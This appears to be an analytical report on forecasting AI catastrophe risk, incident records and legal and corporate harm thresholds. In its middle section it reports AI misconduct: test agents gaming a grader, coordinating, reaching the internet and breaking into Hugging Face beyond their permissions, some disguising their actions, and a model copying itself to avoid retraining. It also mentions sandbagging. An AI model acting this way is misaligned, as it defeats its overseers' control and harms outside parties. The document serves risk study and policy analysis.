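Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers find the abilities, the gap widens to about 30 points. If they don't, it narrows to about 19, mostly because Yael becomes less worried. Weighing the two cases by their probability, Rosenberg and colleagues expect a gap of 21.5 points, so the answer to the best question they found would narrow the gap by only about one point on average. They use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, but a plain weighted average gives a similar 21.7.

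The two also assign the finding different likelihood ratios, perhaps because they picture different events. A worried person who hears that an AI avoided shutdown may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory result that only technically meets the definition. But even with Yael's ratio of 1.48, Blake's estimate would rise only to 0.3%. To get from 0.2% to Yael's 22.9%, Blake would need evidence with a combined ratio of about 150.

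Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The worried group would lower its estimate to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their own estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change theirs. Faster economic growth in the United States, which people often treat as a sign of powerful AI, would make no difference to the median person in either group.

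The groups were much closer on a broader set of harms over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below four out of ten, in each case because of AI. The medians for at least one of them were:

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
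| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

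The two groups can therefore give similar estimates over a thousand years, 30% and 40%, and still disagree seriously about this century. How much they disagree depends heavily on the threshold. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, a factor of 32. For the broader set of harms before 2100, the factor was less than five.

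Most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030, and we will then know which group predicted the early signs better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should change anyone's trust in each group's forecasts for 2100.

### Which questions are worth asking

A question is informative if its answer could change someone's mind and isn't a foregone conclusion. The institute measures this as the value of information, which is roughly how much the answer would change a forecaster's belief, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. A question about an event that would terrify everybody but has almost no chance of happening therefore scores close to zero.

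McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this measure to look for better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and asked most of them to describe a path of increasingly strong warning signs leading up to extinction by AI. Each path forms a conditional tree, a diagram in which every event raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome. The team wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the interviews, then had eight superforecasters estimate how likely each event was and how it would change their probability of extinction by 2100.

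They compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. A question would score 100% if its answer revealed for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

| Question | Source | Share of the maximum possible information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or services | Interviews | 3.55% |
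| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Success of a project to align superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on whether AI passes the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

The answer to the second question would be yes, for example, if AI systems in one country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But that figure rests on the forecasts of eight people, who were fairly sceptical about AI risk and made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. Experts seemed to learn more than superforecasters from questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning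 AI, so a panel of experts might have ranked the questions differently.

Even learning the answer to the top question would resolve only about 6% of these forecasters' uncertainty. The question probably scored so well because it combines a disaster with a failed response. Large-scale deaths alone might lead governments to make AI safer, but a forecaster would have much less reason to expect that if governments had already tried and failed.

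## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to. The incident did little damage, but it probably showed more about how well developers control their models than any incident before it.

### Little damage, poor control

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a very difficult test called ExploitGym. It had relaxed some safeguards, and the models were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity that followed came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, or separate copies of its models, each working on its own task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*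 (2026) reported that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the attack was an attempt to get the test's solutions. The later investigation found that most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They expected the automatic grader to check how they had done it, so they kept looking for ways to satisfy or fool it. The grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

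Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI said the agents also used four accounts on other companies' services but did not affect OpenAI customers' data. Nobody was hurt. One remaining worry is that the agents might have taken a copy of an OpenAI model. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that someone will confirm this before 2027 at 7%, although a theft could have happened and never be confirmed.

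Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*), but told CBS News (2026) that the hack was "very weird and unprecedented". OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. In August it described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

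The damage from this event was minor. Replacing credentials and rebuilding servers presumably cost a tiny fraction of $1.4 billion, the upper limit of Stix and colleagues' mildest category, deviation.

The incident was much more serious when measured by loss of control. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed the immediate fault and restarted the tests. Agents were communicating again by 8 July, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compared the case with a list of warning signs for loss of control. The signs it found included the agent taking resources it had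 no right to and pursuing a different goal from the one its developers intended.

### A step towards takeover or a careless company

Ajeya Cotra was one of the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Her account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), was one of the most alarmed readings of the evidence. She had expected to find a few agents that had each broken out separately. Instead, the team found large groups dividing up the work, with some agents risking failure on their own tasks to help the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised what it was doing.

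Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far AI behaviour has moved towards a takeover, not how probable a takeover is. Someone could accept it and still think AI very unlikely to go the rest of the way. Cotra thinks AI agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. She finds it plausible that such an operation could grow into a takeover, but gives no probability for that step.

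Others saw a company that had neglected routine precautions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI escape responsibility. Lawfare likewise found OpenAI's description of the failure more revealing than the hack. Newport points out in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that ExploitGym tests whether AI can break into systems, so nobody should be surprised when it does. He also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about a possible "breakaway hacking incident".

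Newport wrote before the August reports, when it seemed that one model had proposed an odd plan and a control program had carried it out. That account doesn't fit 1,200 agents working together after OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. His charge of carelessness has held up better, because OpenAI's own timeline supports it.

The two readings are partly compatible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that a company can be responsible for what its models do without fully controlling them. Better containment would probably have protected Hugging Face. But OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test system and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during training that contributed to the research model. A sealed test environment would contain that tendency without removing it. Because OpenAI's containment was poor, the incident provides little evidence about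 whether such models could defeat good containment.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, titled its paper on the incident *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The sociologist Charles Perrow used "normal accident" for failures that are bound to happen now and then in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. The term counts against Khlaaf's view because, if it fits, careful companies will have incidents like this too, though perhaps less often.

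### How surprising it was

An expected event should change an estimate less than a surprising one. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the attack a turning point but wrote that AI developers had long expected something like it. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had tried to copy itself elsewhere when a test led it to believe that a hostile group would retrain it, though under controlled conditions.

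Suppose someone thought an incident like this was 95% likely if advanced AI systems will persistently disobey, and 80% likely if they won't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2. If they started with the earlier forecaster's 20% chance of persistent disobedience and 5% chance of extinction, their extinction estimate would rise only to 5.5%, compared with 9.3% in that example.

Alexander, who is very worried about AI, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that he finds it hard to understand people who changed their minds because of the hack. Newport is calm about AI, but he also thinks that nothing fundamentally surprising happened. The incident therefore gives neither of them much reason to change his view.

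Alexander also replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who found it reassuring that the harm was mild. Alexander answers that if people forecast a hurricane and its first clouds bring only light rain, nobody should conclude that the hurricane will be mild. The comparison assumes that AI incidents will get worse, which a sceptic may doubt. But the harm was probably small mainly because the agents were trying to get a high test score, so we can't infer that an AI system with a more dangerous goal would do equally little damage.

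### An estimate from before and after

Few forecasters published estimates of the probability of AI doom both before and after the incident, so it is hard to tell how much they changed their minds. The blogger Liam Robins published an estimate of 3.38% in mid-2025 and one of 17.42% on 6 August 2026 (Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). The increase looks like a dramatic reaction to the news.

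Most of it was a change of method. Robins first works out an "inside view" from a series of claims about AI, then adjusts it for other considerations. In a year, the inside view rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. But in 2025 Robins had cut it about elevenfold, partly because humanity has always survived so far, and he now considers this a mistake. The new method gives 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% to the inside view. Applied to the old inside view, it would already have produced 15.5%, so new evidence explains only about two of the fourteen percentage points. (The superforecasters' figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, a different threshold from doom, but it contributes only half a point to the result.)

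The incidents also changed Robins' estimate in both directions. He lowered the chance that intelligence makes AI morally good from 30% to 15%, partly because models had hacked other companies while admitting that it was wrong. But he raised the chance that people would identify and stop a dangerous AI from 20% to 30%, because recent warning shots had got the attention of companies and governments. If the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, the first change multiplies the risk by 0.85 ÷ 0.70 = 1.21 and the second by 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875, for a combined increase of about 6%. Robins' greater confidence that AGI is coming soon raised the risk by twice as much.

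We can't infer from one blogger's numbers how forecasters in general reacted. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he had to restart an essay on extinction risk that he had begun before he knew about the incident's "more disturbing aspects". The response to the incident made others more hopeful. Soon after the hack, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. According to Alexander, the letter raised the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points.

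LEAP could provide a better test. Its ninth wave closed on 10 June, a month before the attack, so its organisers could ask the same experts the same questions again. They would still have to separate the effect of the hack from that of everything else that has happened in AI since June.

### Whether AI caused the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in an attack that people directed throughout. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, using sham job interviews among other methods, and hijacked an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own. Segal thought it was the only new element of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

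The loss is far below LEAP's $100 billion threshold, but more than six times the $1 billion used in Metaculus' lower threshold and the prediction-market question about AI losses. Whether it counts under such thresholds depends on what "caused by AI" means.

The loosest rule counts any event in which AI played a part. It includes the Binance theft, but it would also include a theft whose planners used a chatbot only to translate an email.

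A stricter rule counts only losses that would not have happened without AI. This is hard to judge for Binance, because the thieves might have found another way to rob it. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, apparently without any hijacked AI tool. One compromise is to multiply the loss by the chance that it would not have happened without AI. If the thieves would have had a 60% chance of stealing the same amount without the tool, AI's share is 40% of $6.3 billion, or about $2.5 billion. AI's share falls below $1 billion only if that chance was above 84%.

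The strictest rule requires the AI to have done the harm without a person directing it. The Hugging Face intrusion meets this rule, but the Binance theft does not. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's forecasters about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", which a forecaster could reasonably read as either of the two stricter rules.

*OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the security specialist Cris Thomas, who objected that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but the intrusion still counts as an AI-caused event, because the attack needed both OpenAI's decisions and the models' behaviour.

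The choice of rule also matters for small incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near misses, featured these five entries in September 2026. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Entry | AI played a part | Would not have happened without AI | AI did the harm undirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI note-taker reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
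| A man in Florida allegedly used AI to make sexual images of a former neighbour | Yes | Probably | No |
| A California police officer reportedly tracked a woman and her partners with a licence-plate reader system | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| A Kansas police lieutenant monitored his estranged wife with the same kind of system | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| An attacker who seriously injured three five-year-olds in Zürich had reportedly planned it with ChatGPT | Yes | Doubtful | No |
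| **Total** | **5** | **2** | **1** |

The tally falls from five to one even though the facts stay the same. When disasters are rare, deciding whether to count a single incident can also change the estimated rate substantially. If someone's starting belief is equivalent to having seen one billion-dollar AI disaster in twenty years, their estimate of the yearly rate will be twice as high if they count the Binance theft as if they exclude it.

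### How the records rate severity

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, many of which are news stories. Its incident ID numbers had reached 1697 by late September 2026, but they are not an exact count of incidents.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to rate the severity of the same incidents. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model rates each incident on a five-level scale, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for each of 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm.

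The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to find cases in the news. The OECD counts an event as an incident if AI leads to harm "directly or indirectly", so its causal rule is also loose. The monitor separates incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

MIT rates each incident on thirteen types of harm, so adding up the ratings doesn't give the number of incidents. An incident that did severe financial harm and nothing else would get one "severe" rating and twelve "negligible" ones, because "negligible" includes having no reported harm of that type. Adding up only the "severe" ratings can also count an incident more than once, since one incident can do severe harm of several kinds.

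MIT reports that the language model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is good enough for broad patterns, but even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count at the rarest level. If 5 of 1,600 incidents were catastrophic, and the model wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the rest, it would add about 16 false catastrophes to the 5 real ones. MIT recommends treating patterns in the data as indicative and checking them with further analysis.

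A scale of harm also can't measure what made the Hugging Face incident important. It belongs near the bottom by damage, while the Binance theft would be "severe" on the Delphi study's financial scale, one level below "catastrophic". MIT's separate national-security view of the incidents includes a rating for autonomy, which is closer to a scale of control.

### What a rising count can show

The number of recorded incidents can rise because people use AI more, because each use has become more dangerous, or because people report a larger share of the harm. In the invented example below, the count doubles from 200 to 400 in four different ways.

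| | Users | Incidents per million users | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 billion | 4 | 5% | 200 |
| More use | 2 billion | 4 | 5% | 400 |
| More danger | 1 billion | 8 | 5% | 400 |
| More reporting | 1 billion | 4 | 10% | 400 |
| Much more use of safer AI | 4 billion | 2 | 5% | 400 |

In three of the four cases, the total number of incidents really doubled, and governments would have more harm to deal with. But AI became more dangerous to the average user in only one, and in the last it became safer. To tell the cases apart, we would need to know how many people use AI and what share of incidents the archive captures. The number of users is fairly easy to estimate, but the share captured is harder because reporting is voluntary and journalists prefer some stories to others.

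Another problem is that counting incidents by when they entered the archive would make some old harm look new. The Kansas case in the database was in the news in October 2022, and the Zürich attack took place in October 2024, but the archive dates the reports of both to September 2026.

The records also leave out harms that build up over many events. MIT gives job loss as an example. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, the incident count might stay flat while the danger grows.

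Incident records are probably least complete for failures of control inside AI companies, where there may be no outside victim to report them. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the public might never have learned of the July attack if Hugging Face hadn't announced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases in which agents at the major AI companies clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including the apparent motives behind them. If companies did this, the number of known incidents would jump at first, even if the models were behaving no worse.

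## Choosing a threshold for action

To decide whether an AI risk is too high, a government needs to specify a level of harm and the probability of that harm it considers unacceptable. A promise to prevent disasters that kill fifty people includes no probability, and the government can't reduce the probability to zero. Nobody can apply a rule against "a 1% risk" unless it specifies the harm.

### How regulators combine deaths and frequency

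Engineers who assess dams and chemical plants use a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. For each value of N, it shows how many times a year they expect an accident that kills N or more people. This is the exceedance curve again, with yearly frequencies in place of probabilities. A regulator can draw a downward-sloping limit on the same chart, so that the more people an accident would kill, the rarer it has to be.

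Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has set one point on such a limit. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk of an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The criterion goes back to a political judgement about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to large industrial installations. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after some improvements.

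LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Assuming a constant rate over 24 years, that is about one event every 25 years, which is 200 times the rate the British limit allows.

But the limit applies to a single industrial activity, such as one company's chemical site or a railway line that carries dangerous goods, while LEAP's forecast covers all the AI in the world. Two hundred chemical sites exactly at the limit would together also have one such accident every 25 years. If we divided LEAP's rate equally among a dozen leading AI developers, each would be about 17 times over the limit, but each would be within the limit if we divided the rate among the thousands of companies that use AI. We can't use the criterion to judge whether 62% is too high until someone decides what counts as one activity. LEAP's rate would also be lower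 without the events that do only financial damage. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

British limits on individual risk are easier to apply to AI because they concern one person's chance of dying. The limit is one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public who has a risk imposed on them, and HSE regards one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

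LEAP's estimate of a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 implies that the average person has about a one-in-12,000 chance of dying that way each year, if exactly a tenth die. That risk is just within the limit, but more than 80 times the broadly acceptable level. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade implies a risk of about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times the limit.

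The individual test can miss very large disasters, though, because they can add little to any one person's risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". If that catastrophe killed a million people somewhere in the world, each person's yearly risk would be about one in 390,000, well within the individual limit. Regulators therefore need a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

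### Multiplying probability by harm

Economists usually compare risks by their expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For LEAP's two forecasts, counting only the minimum number of deaths at each threshold:

- 62% × 50 deaths = 31 expected deaths
- 2% × 820 million deaths = 16.4 million expected deaths

The less likely disaster has an expected loss about half a million times as large. Its probability would have to fall from 2% to about one in 26 million for the two expected losses to be equal.

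An FN limit can express the same trade-off. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the limit allows the same expected loss at every point. Starting from the British criterion, this expected loss is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year. Under a steeper limit, one accident with 500 deaths would count as worse than ten accidents with 50 deaths each.

Gowers used expected loss to explain why mathematicians should work on AI safety. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for such work, and wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He must have meant 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million. If they instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected number would be 820,000. Both figures leave out future generations,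 which many philosophers would include.

The multiplication is sound, but the result depends on the assumed reduction in risk. Nobody knows whether an institute of mathematicians would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points or by a millionth of that. Gowers reports that the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, readily admits that an international treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more.

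### When tiny probabilities decide everything

If we rank projects by expected loss, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would save 8.2 lives in expectation and so rank above a rescue certain to save eight people. Yet nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, or be sure that the project wouldn't slightly increase the risk. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. The man doubts the promise, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money.

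HSE warns that decisions based on worst cases may bear "little resemblance to reality" and waste money or frighten people needlessly. It also sees a problem with simply comparing costs and benefits, which puts no upper limit on risk. HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept at any probability.

The objection is strong against a project whose claimed effect is tiny, but much weaker against worrying about AI at all, because 2% is not a tiny probability. Even if LEAP's estimate were a hundred times too high, the expected loss would be 164,000 deaths, still over 5,000 times the 31 expected from the smaller disaster. Uncertainty about the 2% therefore hardly affects which disaster matters more, but whether a policy is worth its cost can depend on how much it would lower that probability, which is also uncertain.

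### Why a lower threshold may still be useful

Courts can fine a company that causes fifty deaths, and the fine may deter others, but they can't fine anyone after human extinction. Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if they could never pay the damages they might owe. Trout (2024), who proposes a compulsory government insurance programme for AI developers, notes that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks. A rule meant to prevent extinction therefore has to take effect earlier, when a company does something dangerous or causes a lesser harm.

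Precautions against smaller disasters may also prevent the largest ones, but only if the disasters share a cause. For example, better railway software might lower the chance of an event that kills fifty people by five percentage points without changing the chance of losing a tenth of humanity. Better monitoring of AI agents, at the same cost, might lower the chance of fifty deaths by only one percentage point, but also lower the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by a hundredth of a percentage point. The railway software would save 2.5 lives in expectation, while the monitoring would save about 82,000.

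A government that looked only at the chance of fifty deaths would choose the railway software. So a low threshold can work well as a legal trigger and still be a bad way to choose between precautions.

### Where the law draws the line

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has a threshold close to LEAP's in deaths but far lower in money. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or in more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of three things:

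- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Since serious injuries count, an incident could meet the threshold without killing anyone. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the number at more than 100 people. An incident must also meet the conditions on cause. The Binance theft cost over six times the $1 billion threshold, but people directed it, so it probably wouldn't qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion involved models evading control, but it did far too little damage.

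The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, but it does not forbid companies to create a catastrophic risk. Most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion arguably fits this description, since some of the agents disguised what they were doing.

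New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 or more deaths or at least $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's conduct. A court could read "probable" as more likely than not, which would exclude a 1% chance of mass death, even though such a risk could well be both foreseeable and material. The legislature later adopted California's definition. The amended text from the New York State Senate adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

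New York's amended act and a similar law in Illinois both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Unlike those states, Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

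All three states define the harm with a number but describe its probability with adjectives. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' emphasis on transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a developer could follow its own framework faithfully and still release a very dangerous model. Moses (2026) observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

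This may change after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The same week, Newsom released an expert panel's proposals for baseline safety standards, a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and a 48-hour deadline for reporting most incidents (Newsweek, 2026, *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*).

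Another proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor. This cap would depend on what AI can do, regardless of how many people it had harmed. None of the proposals is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

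The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm to such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights, but it doesn't specify a number of deaths. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the act's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Under the code, published in July 2025, companies must define tiers of risk by what their models can do and set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

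### Where companies draw it

Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In December 2025, scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability.

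The table compares some of the companies' definitions of harm with the legal ones and with the British criterion for industrial sites.

| Source of the threshold | Level of harm | Probability that is too high |
|---|---|---|
| California, and New York and Illinois from January 2027 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
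| EU code of practice | Large-scale harm, with no number | Companies set their own criteria |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |
| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | Not stated |
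| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened risk" |
| HSE, for one industrial activity | 50 or more deaths in one accident | One in 5,000 a year |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't specify what chance of that harm the company would accept, whether 1% a year or one in a million. A company always accepts some risk when it chooses its safeguards, but if it never writes down how much, outsiders can't tell when it has relaxed its standards. Companies that can't honestly give a single probability could publish a range.

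The assessment covered what companies had written, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests. The scores also involve some judgement, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. But these problems don't affect the main finding, since anyone can check whether a framework includes a probability.

### Capability thresholds

Before releasing a model, companies can't measure the harm it will do, but they can test its capabilities, so most of their frameworks rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months.

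Stelling and colleagues say such a threshold should use the capability as a measurable proxy for risk, alongside a second measure of how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches the capability, the safeguards must meet a matching standard, and if they can't, the company pauses development or deployment. The main advantage is that the company gets a signal before the harm occurs. Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes, but nobody can learn that way from an irreversible disaster.

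The disadvantage is that capability is only one of the factors that determine risk. Suppose a model can help someone build a weapon. Each year there is a 5% chance that a capable group tries to use it that way, a 10% chance that the safeguards fail to stop the group, and a 20% chance that the attack then kills at least fifty people. The yearly risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1%, or one in 1,000, which is five times the British limit for an industrial site. If the safeguards failed only 1% of the time, the model would still have crossed the same capability threshold, but the risk would be one in 10,000, half the limit.

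To distinguish these cases, a company would need a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users get past them. Stelling and colleagues found no company with one. The 5% could also rise without any change to the model, for instance if more criminals learned to use it. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on tracking such external changes.

Capability thresholds can also trigger action too late. A model might hide an ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during testing, before OpenAI released the main model involved. A threshold also covers only the dangers its designers thought of. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on having a process for finding new kinds of risk.

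### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, wants the US government to estimate the cost of AI disasters in advance. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, take terrorism insurance as their model. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government shares insurers' largest losses from terrorism. Since 2016 the programme has included a yearly "data call":

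1. The Treasury's insurance office describes an imaginary attack in detail. The 2026 scenario combined an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider.
2. Insurers estimate what the attack would cost them, and how much of the bill the government would have to pay. All but the smallest have had to take part since 2017.
3. An outside firm combines and anonymises the answers, then gives the totals to the Treasury.

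One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused estimated losses of more than $240 billion, over twice LEAP's financial threshold. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, from which policymakers would learn how a disaster might unfold and roughly what it would cost. They think underwriters would also keep the scenarios realistic, because estimating losses is their job.

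Losses from AI disasters might be far harder to estimate than those from a bomb, because the disasters might be global and one could set off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that many of the likely parts of an AI disaster, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, are events insurers already study. They add that terrorism seemed impossible to insure in 2001.

That is a good case for trying the exercise, but a decision needs both the cost of a disaster and its probability. Insurers take the scenario as given and estimate only its cost. A disaster that costs $240 billion has an expected loss of $48 million a year if its yearly probability is one in 5,000, and $2.4 billion if it is one in 100. EconoFact gives the lack of reliable incident data as one reason insurers are wary of covering large AI losses.

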